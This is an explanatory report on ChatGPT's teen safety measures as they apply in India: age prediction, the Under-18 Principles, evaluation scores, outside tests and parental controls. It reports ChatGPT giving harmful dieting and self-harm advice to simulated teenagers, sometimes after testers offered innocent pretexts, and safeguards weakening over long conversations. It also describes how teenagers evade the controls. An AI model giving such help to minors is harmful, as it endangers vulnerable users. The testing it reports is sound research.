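The number of people who get the wrong settings depends on the model's two error rates. Suppose there are *N* accounts with one user each, and a share *m* of them belong to minors. If the model misses a share *a* of the minors, *N* × *m* × *a* minors get adult settings. If it wrongly flags a share *b* of the adults as minors, *N* × (1 − *m*) × *b* adults get restricted settings.

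The table uses one million accounts, of which 20% belong to minors. All the inputs are invented to show how the calculation works, except the 12% miss rate, which comes from reporting about ChatGPT.

| How readily the model flags an account | Miss rate (*a*) | False-alarm rate (*b*) | Minors with adult settings | Adults with restricted settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 20% | 2% | 40,000 | 16,000 |
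| Moderately | 12% | 5% | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| Readily | 5% | 15% | 10,000 | 120,000 |

With the same signals, OpenAI can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Going from the middle row to the bottom one protects 14,000 more minors and restricts 80,000 more adults. There is a good case for accepting many false alarms, because an adult with teen settings can still use ChatGPT for most things and may be able to appeal, while a 14-year-old with adult settings may see material that OpenAI considers unsuitable. The case would be stronger if adult settings included erotica, but more adults would then notice and resent the restriction, which would put OpenAI under more commercial pressure to avoid false alarms.

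The results also depend on the share of minors. If minors held 10% of the accounts instead of 20%, the rates in the middle row would leave 12,000 minors with adult settings and restrict 45,000 adults. About one in three accounts in the under-18 experience would then belong to an adult, compared with fewer than one in five before, even though the rates are the same. A global average would therefore be of little use for judging results in India, where the mix of ages is different.

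### One account, three people

The formula treats each account as having one user. Suppose a mother shares her ChatGPT account with her 16-year-old daughter and 13-year-old son. She opened it two years ago with her real date of birth, and all three use it on her phone. She asks about recipes and her work, and the children ask about homework in the evening. Age prediction produces one result for the account, which can't be right for all three.

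If the model classifies the account as an adult's, both children get adult settings. The classification is in a sense correct, because the account belongs to their mother, and both the account's age and her stated age support it. The children's habits may also be hard to detect, since they can use the phone only when their mother is at home and not using it.

If the children's homework leads ChatGPT to estimate that the user is under 18, the children get the right protections and their mother gets an email inviting her to verify her age. If she accepts, she takes a selfie, Persona confirms that she is an adult, and ChatGPT removes the teen protections for everyone who uses the account. OpenAI also stops predicting the user's age, so nothing the children type later will restore the protections, which they would have kept if their mother had ignored the email.

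If the daughter had opened the account instead and given her true age, all three would have the under-18 experience, which is safe for the children and a minor nuisance for their mother. But when the daughter turned 18, her 15-year-old brother would lose the protections too.

Account sharing could easily leave more teenagers on adult settings than the model's errors on minors' own accounts. In the middle row of the table, the model gives adult settings to 24,000 minors who have their own accounts. Suppose a teenager also uses one in ten of the 800,000 adults' accounts, and the model leaves nine in ten of these shared accounts on adult settings. Another 72,000 teenagers would then have adult settings, three times as many as the model missed. These proportions are also invented, but surveys of Indian families suggest that sharing a phone is very common. Family members who share a phone can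 keep separate accounts by logging in and out, but this takes some effort, and many Indian teenagers have no email address of their own.

Applying teen protections when a user's age is uncertain does little for this family, because OpenAI has no reason to doubt the age on an old account with a plausible adult birth date. Age prediction assumes a single user, much like the safety tools the Blueprint criticises for this. SuperKalam's *The many hurdles ChatGPT for Teens safeguards could run into*, an exam-preparation site's summary of an Indian Express article, lists shared devices as a significant obstacle to checking ages in India.

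A mother who shares her account with her child could leave it in the under-18 experience, or verify her age and then turn on "Reduce sensitive content", a setting also available to adults. OpenAI warns that this setting does not restore all the teen protections. OpenAI could ask, before it removes the protections, whether anyone under 18 also uses the account. It could also keep running age prediction after verification and treat a sudden run of school homework as a sign of a second user. Some adults would object to that, since one reason to verify is to avoid having their behaviour analysed.

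### Exam candidates and mixed languages

Even when people have separate accounts, telling teenagers from adults is hard in India because so many of ChatGPT's adult users there are young. Behaviour can distinguish a 14-year-old from a 45-year-old fairly easily, but a 17-year-old in the last year of school and an 18-year-old in the first year of college lead similar lives. Having more users close to the age limit should therefore lead to more errors in both directions.

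Competitive exams for government jobs and university places make the overlap worse, because very large numbers of Indian adults study for them every year. Candidates for the civil service exam must be at least 21, but many begin with school history and geography textbooks. A 24-year-old who asks ChatGPT about a class 8 chapter on the Mughal Empire every evening will look rather like a 13-year-old, at least by topic and time of day. If the model mistakes the candidate for a minor, they will receive reminders to work through the homework step by step, which will probably irritate someone who finished school years ago and needs a sample answer quickly.

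The time of day when someone uses ChatGPT is also an uncertain guide to age. Many Indian schools run separate morning and afternoon shifts, so an afternoon-shift pupil may be free at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. A model that learned school-day patterns mainly from American users would misinterpret this activity. OpenAI says it uses the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy, so the model may have adapted to India since January. Only published results could confirm that.

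Mixed languages may be less of a problem for the system than judging what a topic implies about age. Current language models can recognise topics well in widely spoken languages, including Tamil and Hindi typed with English letters, though probably less well in smaller ones. The age of the account and the hours of use do not depend on language. Locker combinations and summer camps suggest an American child, while an Indian child is more likely to mention tuition classes or board exams, which adults also discuss as parents, tutors and candidates. The outside test used American topics, so it gives little evidence of how the model handles Indian ones.

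### Age signals from phones and app stores

The Blueprint mentions that OpenAI could also get a user's age range from the phone. Apple and Google have both built tools for this.

Apple's tool gives an app a user's age range without revealing the date of birth. According to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, users can have the phone ask each time an app requests the range, always share it or never share it. The tool came with iOS 26, the 2025 version of the iPhone's software, and Apple later adapted it to a Texas law on app stores, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Google's version, Play Age Signals, sorts users into four bands (0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18 or over). It also tells the app whether someone has verified the age or whether a parent manages the account, according to Educate and Empower Kids' *Apple and Google’s Age Signals are a HUGE Win*, a post by a US campaign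 group that favours the idea. Google's tool would matter more in India, where most phones run Android, but it too was a response to US state laws. OpenAI's published examples of signals include neither tool.

For a teenager with their own phone, an app-store age signal could work much better than age prediction. ChatGPT would have the user's age band from the first message, without weeks of monitoring their behaviour, and OpenAI would learn less about them. If a parent set up the phone with the child's real age, the child could not change the result by typing a different year into ChatGPT. But the signal does not reach someone who opens ChatGPT in a browser, and an iPhone user can choose never to share their age range. OpenAI could apply the teen settings whenever the signal is missing, which would give adults a reason to share theirs.

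On a shared phone, the app store's age signal would normally describe the mother, because the phone and the app-store account are hers. ChatGPT would receive an age band of 18 or over, perhaps marked as verified, and would have even more reason to apply adult settings when her children use it. The signal would help only if ChatGPT compared it with the user's behaviour and was more cautious when the two conflicted.

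Separate profiles within one account would deal with sharing more directly. ChatGPT could let each family member choose a name when the app opens, as video services do, with teen settings on the children's profiles and a passcode on the parent's. Children could still get round this by learning the passcode, a real risk in families that share passwords. But the family would not need a second phone or another email address, and the parent could verify their own age without removing the children's protections.

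## What ChatGPT may and may not say to teenagers

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to follow stricter rules in its replies once it treats a user as under 18. OpenAI added these rules, called the Under-18 Principles, to the Model Spec on 18 December 2025, after showing a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association.

OpenAI based the principles on four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first, to encourage offline relationships and sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be clear about what they can expect. These commitments can conflict. For example, a 16-year-old who asks how much alcohol is dangerous may find a lecture condescending but take a full answer as a guide to drinking.

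### Subjects with stricter rules

Most of the subjects that OpenAI's policies for teenagers cover also appear in the Blueprint's advice to the industry, such as suicide, self-harm, dangerous stunts and body ideals. The policies also limit access to age-restricted goods and services. If a teenager is in immediate danger, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

The current principles, as the Youth AI Safety Institute quotes them, bar first-person sexual or violent role-play "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit". Read strictly, this rule forbids a text adventure in which a 14-year-old plays Arjuna, the archer hero of the *Mahabharata*, during the epic's great battle. ChatGPT could presumably still retell the battle in the third person.

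OpenAI tries to reduce content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. Its summaries of the rule don't mention skin colour. That omission matters in India, where companies have long sold skin-lightening creams to young people. A girl who asks whether she would look prettier with fairer skin needs much the same care as one who asks whether she is too fat.

A teenager cannot turn off the Under-18 Principles by asking, because they are hard rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which a user can change. ChatGPT's usual politeness is a default, so an adult can ask it for a string of insults and get one.

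### Feelings and friendship

OpenAI updated the principles in August 2026. According to the company, ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language with teenagers, should not lead them to depend on it emotionally, and should never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It also should not write as if it had a body. So it should not tell a 15-year-old that it missed her or that it is giving her a hug.

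Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship" with the model. Her comment appears in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety protections* (2026), the Indian newspaper The Pioneer's version of an Associated Press report. The rule matters for India because many of the children surveyed in Maharashtra like AI for this human feel.

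OpenAI also trains its models not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. The main argument for this is that a sympathetic chatbot can delay real help. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) argues that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can create a false sense of an ongoing relationship with a therapist, and that chatbots should quickly refer distressed teenagers to a person.

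But a teenager in a small Indian town may have no school counsellor or psychiatrist nearby, and may be afraid to tell their parents. For them, a chatbot that lets them talk for ten minutes and then suggests talking to an aunt or calling a helpline is probably better than one that only gives the helpline number. The principles leave room for this kindness, as long as ChatGPT does not replace people.

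The line between kindness and pretended friendship is less clear. Torney and Radesky point out that teenagers can set ChatGPT's style to be more "warm" and "enthusiastic", and that a warm voice can affect a teenager whatever the model says about its feelings. OpenAI could easily remove these options for users under 18, which would make the rule more convincing.

### From a written rule to a reply

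OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. To apply its principles in ChatGPT's replies, the company first writes more detailed safety policies, which set stricter limits for teenagers on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. It then trains the model with additional examples on these subjects, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for models released in August.

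In a common form of such training, the model writes several replies to a difficult message, a grader scores them against the policy, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model learns a tendency to follow the policy. This tendency usually carries over to new messages, but not always in the way the developers intended.

Adults and teenagers use the same model, so ChatGPT applies the rules for teenagers by turning on a set of prompts, settings and classifiers for their accounts. The prompts are written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. A classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories, such as allowed and not allowed, and can catch a message or reply that the main model handles badly.

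OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) shows how a classifier can work. In March OpenAI released six teen safety policies for outside developers to use with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download. The developer gives the model a policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, then returns a decision. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

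The six policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. None is specifically about suicide or emotional dependence, although everyone.ai, a non-profit that advised on the policies, wrote its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance. OpenAI calls the set a starting point and says it uses further policies and safeguards itself.

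Even with training, prompts and classifiers, ChatGPT does not always follow the Model Spec. OpenAI says this happens because training can lag behind changes to the text, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or miss unusual situations. The company also usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI could therefore publish a rule for teenagers some weeks before ChatGPT follows it reliably.

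### A 15-year-old asks how to lose weight

Suppose a 15-year-old girl wants to lose 5 kg before her cousin's wedding next month. The table compares how ChatGPT should answer her and an adult who asks the same questions. The answers are illustrations based on OpenAI's published rules, not real output.

| Message | Adult | User under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| How can I lose 5 kg in a month? | Says that this is fast, suggests a slower pace and offers a meal plan with a daily calorie range | Explains that a growing body needs regular meals, and suggests balanced food, sleep and exercise she enjoys, with no calorie limit |
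| Can you make the plan stricter? | Adjusts it within safe limits | Declines, explains why and asks what is worrying her |
| Do I look fat in this photo? | May give a tactful opinion | Does not judge her body, but offers to help her choose an outfit |
| I've been skipping meals and hiding it. | Stops giving diet advice and suggests professional help | Does the same, encourages her to tell an adult she trusts and does not help her keep it secret |

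ChatGPT gives the girl useful answers to most of her questions. Refusing to answer would be easier to build, but it would teach her little about food, and she could easily find a crash diet elsewhere. Her answers differ most from an adult's at the start of the conversation, when nothing is obviously wrong. The difference is smallest at the end, when an adult would also need help.

Questions on the same subject can also call for different answers. Many Hindus fast during Navratri, a festival of nine nights, and a 15-year-old who asks what she can eat on those days wants an ordinary answer about fruit, milk and permitted flours. If she then asks how to continue for another three weeks because she likes the weight loss, ChatGPT should respond quite differently. A classifier would mishandle one of these questions if it blocked every mention of teenagers and fasting or treated all religious fasting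 as harmless.

All of this assumes that ChatGPT has identified her as a teenager. If she used her mother's account, she would probably get the answers meant for adults unless she mentioned that she was 15.

### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI first published separate test results for users under 18 in August 2026. It took difficult examples from real use and measured how often its models followed the rules for teenagers. Sol is the model for Plus and Pro subscriptions, while Luna appears to be the new default for the free tier and the cheaper Go plan.

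| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

The free model does about as well as the paid one, which is good news for India, where most people use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the one-in-five failure rate on dieting should not be read as the rate for ordinary questions. The scores are more useful for comparing subjects, though some subjects may have harder examples.

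Eating disorders have the lowest score, probably because a harmful request about food can look ordinary. Sexual role-play is usually recognisable from the text alone, but whether a question about calories is harmful depends on who is asking and why, and the most important clue may have come twenty messages earlier.

OpenAI says it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. This is surprising for eating disorders, where the score rose by 17 percentage points. The test may have used few examples, but OpenAI does not say how many. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported further gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in all six subjects, the largest in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. For Astra, OpenAI built the rules for teenagers into post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

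### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After an hour of friendly talk, the instruction to take care with a teenager is a small part of a long text, and the model may keep the same friendly tone instead of following the instruction. A worrying remark near the beginning can also have less effect on replies as the subject changes. Developers train models on many long conversations, but they cannot cover every way a conversation might go.

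Risk can also build up without any single alarming message. A boy might mention that he sleeps badly, then that he has left the cricket team, and later that he has given his bat away. A classifier that checks one message at a time would find nothing wrong. Common Sense Media called such clues "missed breadcrumbs" and concluded that chatbots process messages somewhat independently. The main model normally receives the earlier messages too, so this is not literally true of it, but it may describe how the model behaves. OpenAI has since added what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations.

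A simpler reason is also that every reply is another chance to make a mistake. OpenAI tests this with simulated users who keep pushing the model towards a bad answer, and measures the share of replies that follow its policies. On self-harm, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%. If mistakes happened at random, ten replies would include at least one violation about 29% of the time with the older model and 65% with the newer one (1 − 0.901¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

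Real mistakes are not random, and few teenagers argue as persistently as a simulated attacker. The tests also are not specific to users under 18. Still, OpenAI describes the fall as statistically significant. It released the model after finding no increase in bad replies about self-harm in trials with real users, and promised to investigate why the two results differed. The fall shows that a newer model is not always safer in long conversations, even when it does better on single replies.

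### Outside tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, ran the best-known early test and published it as *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. Bridget asked about self-harm and suicide, Sophie about eating disorders, and Brad about drugs and alcohol. The researchers used 20 prompts for each, in conversations of up to two hours. ChatGPT often gave detailed, personalised help with the behaviour it had just warned against.

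Eating disorders produced the highest rate of harmful replies, at 66%, according to *Fake friend*, Altiorem's summary of the study. Nearly half of all harmful replies also offered a personalised follow-up. OpenAI responded that some conversations "may start out benign or exploratory" and then become more sensitive, and that its work was continuing, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. This response hardly explains why ChatGPT gave the advice after recognising the danger, though it describes many conversations fairly.

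CCDH carried out the study before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and before it introduced parental controls, age prediction or the Under-18 Principles. The 66% figure is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT today. But it suggests that dieting was already a weak point, as it still is in OpenAI's own scores.

On 16 September 2025 CCDH tested GPT-5 with an account for a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Researchers held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily answer a question, they sometimes gave an innocent reason for asking. They reported the 20 most harmful replies to OpenAI, which responded to only one, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Two conversations are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT fails, but leaving 19 of 20 reports unanswered is a poor result for a reporting system.

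OpenAI updated GPT-5 a few weeks later. On a new set of difficult examples, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Neither of CCDH's tests covers this improvement.

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab, which studies technology and mental health, published their assessment in November 2025, after the update. They tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI with Llama 4. For ChatGPT, they used teenagers' accounts with parental controls on. Claude had no settings for teenagers because Anthropic requires its users to be adults.

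The testers played teenagers with conditions including depression, psychosis and eating disorders, both in single messages and in long conversations. All four chatbots had become much better at responding to explicit talk of suicide. They did worse when symptoms emerged gradually, often looking for a physical cause or offering general advice when a teenager urgently needed a doctor. The assessment is more useful for identifying such patterns than for ranking the chatbots, since its main findings are descriptions rather than failure rates. It also predates the Under-18 Principles by a month.

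The largest and newest test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it reviews, according to the assessment. Its staff sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before and half after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, mostly from accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17.

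For the mental health part, three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 different prompts and decided in advance that 201 should get a crisis resource in reply. Testers recorded whether each reply named a helpline or referred the user to a professional or another medical service, and whether it encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists considered necessary. It also fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms.

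ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. But it still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person, despite the August rule. The models can take up to three months to catch up with the Model Spec, and testing ended within that time, on 28 September, so later versions may follow the rule better. That wouldn't help parents who read about the rule in August and assumed it already worked.

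The institute's results look much worse than OpenAI's score of about 98% on self-harm, but both can be right. OpenAI usually measures whether a reply contains something its policies forbid. Suppose a reply gently discourages a girl from hurting herself but names no helpline. That omission matters a great deal to a parent, but the reply might still pass OpenAI's test while failing the institute's.

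The institute believes the teen mode itself made things worse in some respects, but this is harder to establish. OpenAI replaced its main models on 6 August, during the first round of testing, and released GPT-6 Astra during the second. The institute used only paid accounts in the first round and added free ones in the second. It acknowledges that changes in the model could explain some of the difference. Replies also became about half as long. The institute thinks this generally helps teenagers, but a short reply may leave out a referral.

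NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported that the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and that its director, Tom Siegel, recommended that teenagers not use it. Common Sense Media had rated it a moderate risk in the summer of 2025 and a high risk that October. The ratings got worse even though OpenAI's scores mostly improved, partly because the 2026 assessment combined the general test with the mental health test, which ChatGPT had already failed. The rating also gives great weight to rare but severe harms, so ChatGPT could still be harmless for most homework.

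OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors, and the institute made the corrections it thought were justified. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its system card on 22 September, six days before the tests ended, so most of the results probably predate these two models. Only repeating the same prompts would show whether the new models do better.

### Hindi, other Indian languages and mixed text

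None of these outside tests reports results in Hindi, another Indian language or mixed Hindi-English, and the institute used only American accounts. OpenAI does not break down its scores for users under 18 by language either, although it publishes guides for families in more than 50 languages. The results above are therefore weak evidence of how well the rules protect a teenager who writes to ChatGPT in Hindi or Tamil.

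Current models handle the main Indian languages well and can probably detect an explicit statement about suicide in Hindi. Indirect remarks are more likely to cause errors, as they are in English. A student might type "bahut tension hai, khane ka mann nahi karta", which means "I'm very stressed and don't feel like eating". The cause could be an upcoming exam, depression or an eating disorder. Hindi typed in English letters also has no standard spelling, so a classifier trained mostly on English might miss a phrase that the main model interprets correctly.

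A good reply in India also needs local information. The American testers looked for 988, the US crisis line, which is no use to a teenager in India. OpenAI shows local helplines through a partner called ThroughLine, but a number helps only if it works and someone answers in a language the caller speaks. India's government runs Tele-MANAS, a mental health helpline in many Indian languages. A test could easily check whether ChatGPT recommends it.

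OpenAI leaves developers at other companies to translate its teen safety policies for their own products. An Indian company with a Marathi homework app could translate the policy on body ideals in an afternoon, but it would also need to add local examples, such as remarks about skin colour, and test the result on messages from real teenagers.

The institute's method would suit India well. Indian psychiatrists could adapt its 390 prompts, write each in English, Hindi and mixed Hindi-English, and send them from teenagers' accounts in India. If ChatGPT recommended help for 90% of the urgent messages in English but only 70% in Hindi, OpenAI would know to improve its responses in Hindi.

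## Parental controls and self-harm alerts

ChatGPT applies its rules for teenagers to any account it treats as a teenager's, but parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager each have an account and agree to link them. OpenAI released the controls to all ChatGPT users on 29 September 2025, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Coverage of the Blueprint more than four months later presented them as new.

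### Linking two accounts

Either the parent or the teenager can start linking their accounts. A parent opens the settings in a web browser, enters the teenager's email address or phone number and sends an invitation. The teenager receives a link by email or text, and nothing changes until they accept. A parent can link with several teenagers, but each teenager can have only one linked parent or guardian, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of the end of November 2026.

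The option to send the invitation by text message is useful in India, where many teenagers have no email address, but it works best for those with their own phone number. If a family shares one phone, the invitation arrives on the phone that sent it, and the teenager still needs a separate account from the parent. To accept, the teenager must sign in to the account associated with the number or address that received the invitation, which could be confusing if both accounts use the same number.

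### What a parent can change and see

The table lists the main settings on the November help page.

| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Adds safeguards against graphic content, viral challenges, role-play and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models | On |
| Saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use details it has saved about the teenager | On in most places |
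| Voice and image generation | Two separate switches for these features | On |
| Cloud browser | Lets ChatGPT Work, the version that carries out longer tasks, visit public websites | On |
| Study mode | Starts new chats with guided learning | Off |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT at set times | Off |

A parent who links the accounts without changing any settings gets the extra content safeguards and safety notifications, but no quiet hours. In August, the help page, then called OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed model training as off by default, but by November the default was on. The Blueprint also promised that parents could turn off chat history, but the November page has a switch for memory and none for chat history.

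Quiet hours block ChatGPT during a set period, such as 8 pm to 10 am, but do not limit a teenager's total time on it, according to a WIRED article reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). Parents could at first set only one period but can now set several, so a family could block ChatGPT both overnight and during an afternoon tuition class. Some changes to settings take time or apply only to new conversations. This may partly explain the "delayed enforcement" that Zhu reported in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, a study for the US-based Family Online Safety Institute that used a simulated teenager's account.

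Linking accounts does not let a parent read conversations or watch them as they happen. The teenager can see which settings are on but cannot change them. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent then gets a notice, loses control of the settings and receives no more alerts.

Letting teenagers unlink their accounts from a parent's has some advantages. Teenagers who couldn't unlink might never agree to link in the first place, and the notice a parent gets when a teenager unlinks is a reason to ask how the teenager is doing. But unlinking also lets a teenager turn off the self-harm alerts when they are most needed.

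### From a message to an alert

When a teenager with a linked account writes something that suggests serious self-harm, OpenAI handles it in four steps:

1. Software detects the message.
2. A small team of specially trained reviewers decides whether there are signs of acute distress.
3. If there are, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification, depending on the parent's settings.
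4. The parent reads a brief description of the type of concern, with links to sources of support, and decides what to do.

The alert contains no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript. Alerts are on by default, but they may not work for the first few hours after the accounts are linked.

The human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes time. It also reduces the teenager's privacy, since the reviewers presumably read at least some of what the teenager wrote, which the parent never does. OpenAI would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent, which is a reasonable choice for self-harm in most families.

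The alerts now cover more than self-harm. OpenAI extended them to accounts banned for violent activity, and said it did not mean to include fiction, gaming or general anger. In August 2026 it added signs of disordered eating. These alerts work only in ordinary chats, so a teenager who plans a crash diet in ChatGPT Work will not trigger one. OpenAI is also gradually introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

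### The police as a last resort

OpenAI changed its position on involving the police in self-harm cases within a few weeks. In August 2025, it said it was not referring these cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. On 16 September, it said it might involve the police in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent. When it released the parental controls two weeks later, it was still working out the process for doing so. WIRED remarked that it was unclear how OpenAI would coordinate with the police, especially outside the United States.

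As of November 2026, OpenAI's help page told parents to call the emergency services if someone was in immediate danger, but still did not mention whether OpenAI would call them itself.

The condition that OpenAI "can't reach" a parent is also hard to apply. A parent may sleep through a text sent at 2 am, and OpenAI has not explained how it would know this or how long it would wait. It would then need to find the teenager, whose account may not include a home address, and the right police force, because each Indian state runs its own. OpenAI has published no procedure for any of this in India, so Indian parents cannot count on anyone to call the police for them.

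### Helplines and alerts in India

When ChatGPT detects possible distress, it can show a short message with local helplines, whether or not the user has a linked account. OpenAI's partner ThroughLine selects the helplines by the user's location. OpenAI does not pass the conversation on to the helpline, according to its page *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. That page also refers users outside the United States to an online directory, Find A Helpline. The directory's page *Helplines in India* includes the government's Tele-MANAS and the charity Samaritans Mumbai, both by phone, and Snehi, which people can also reach by text or WhatsApp.

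ChatGPT refers at least some Indian users to the Tele-MANAS helpline. In South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026), P Jawahar Lal Nehru, a senior psychologist at the helpline's Hyderabad centre, said that people call after long conversations in which ChatGPT eventually suggested the helpline's number, 14416. The article doesn't give the number of these callers or their ages, but it is the best available evidence that the referral works in India.

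Tele-MANAS suits teenagers because it is free, is open all night, offers 20 languages and does not ask for a name. It took more than 3.4 million calls between October 2022 and April 2026. Its counsellors must call back after an emergency, a report of domestic violence or a call that ends abruptly. This rule is sensible when callers have their own phones, but if a girl has borrowed her father's phone to talk about him, he may answer when the counsellor calls back.

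OpenAI's documents give less detail about how alerts to parents work in India. OpenAI lists email, text message and push notification as the channels, but not WhatsApp, the app an Indian parent is most likely to check. It does not say which languages it sends alerts in. On the Kannada version of its page about Trusted Contact, a similar alert feature for adults, the explanation of how the feature works is in English. The alerts may be better translated, but a parent who reads only Kannada could have trouble finding out what they have signed up for.

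One advantage of text messages in India is that they reach basic phones without an internet connection. Many families with a single smartphone probably also have a basic phone, and a parent who takes the basic phone to work could receive an alert while the children are at home with the smartphone.

### How many families use the controls

OpenAI has not published how many families have linked accounts, one of the figures Torney and Radesky asked for in August 2026. They expect the number to be low because most families never understood or adopted the parental controls on social media.

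Few parents use the monitoring tools on other services. *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing, reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using them, and that fewer than 10% of teenagers' Instagram accounts had supervision turned on at the end of 2022. If ChatGPT did as well as Instagram, a perfect alert system would still miss more than nine in ten families. More parents might use ChatGPT's controls, since a warning about self-harm could interest them more than a list of their child's followers. But an Indian family first needs two accounts, which will keep use down.

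Parents use controls built into devices more than controls in individual apps. In a 2025 survey of American families, 47% of parents said they used screen-time controls on smartphones. Parents may exaggerate in surveys, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. A parent sets up the phone once, whereas the average American teenager uses about 40 apps, each with its own controls or none.

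It is also unclear how much parental controls help the families who do use them. The Assembly's paper cites a 2023 review by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone, who found only one study that compared children's experiences online before and after their parents began using controls. That study found no effect. Most of the other studies asked parents whether they were satisfied, and even those results were mixed. One study is far too little evidence to show that controls are useless, but companies have little basis for claiming that they work.

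### Getting round the controls

Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT's controls within a month of their release and concluded that determined teenagers can easily get around them. Experts interviewed for Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* agreed. According to the Assembly's paper, a British regulator found in 2024 that 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade their parents' supervision and 68% knew of ways to do it.

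A teenager can refuse a parent's invitation to link ChatGPT accounts, or unlink them later, but the parent will know. It is easier to avoid the controls by keeping the linked account for homework and opening another with a false date of birth. The parent gets no notice because the first account is still linked. Age prediction should eventually catch the second account, but it missed such accounts in a week of outside testing. Using ChatGPT without logging in is an even simpler way to avoid the controls.

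A teenager who shares his mother's phone may not need a second account to get around quiet hours. If she stays logged in, he can switch to her account. These families need quiet hours less, though. Many teenagers who share a phone already have to ask each time they go online, and a mother who keeps the phone beside her bed can control its use better than any setting could.

### How fast alerts arrive

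At the launch, OpenAI expected alerts to reach parents within hours, according to WIRED. In Common Sense Media's tests in October 2025, they frequently took more than 24 hours. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* (Belanger, 2025) reports on a letter in which critics of the controls wrote that acute suicidal crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours. If so, a parent alerted a day later may have missed the most dangerous period and the chance to stay with their child through it, though the alert could still lead to a doctor's appointment.

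Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) got a somewhat different result in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They tested seven types of risk using a child's account linked to a parent's inbox. Alerts were intermittent, coming most often for physical harm and less often for pornography and health questions. Conversations about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations produced none. When alerts did come, they usually arrived soon after the conversation, though the delay varied from day to day.

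OpenAI never promised alerts about fraud or malware, so their absence is not a fault in the system. Parents might want to know that their child is being cheated out of money, but alerting them to everything would be almost like letting them read the child's chats. The missed alerts about physical harm are more worrying, but they are hard to judge because the researchers did not establish how many of those conversations were serious enough for OpenAI's reviewers to contact a parent.

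Both tests are about a year old, and OpenAI may have hired more reviewers since. But in October 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reported that parents were still not getting the warnings they expected. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the typical delay and the share of alerts that take longer than, say, an hour. Figures for India would be especially useful, because a reviewer who reads Tamil may not be on duty at midnight in Chennai.

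### Parents without an account or the time

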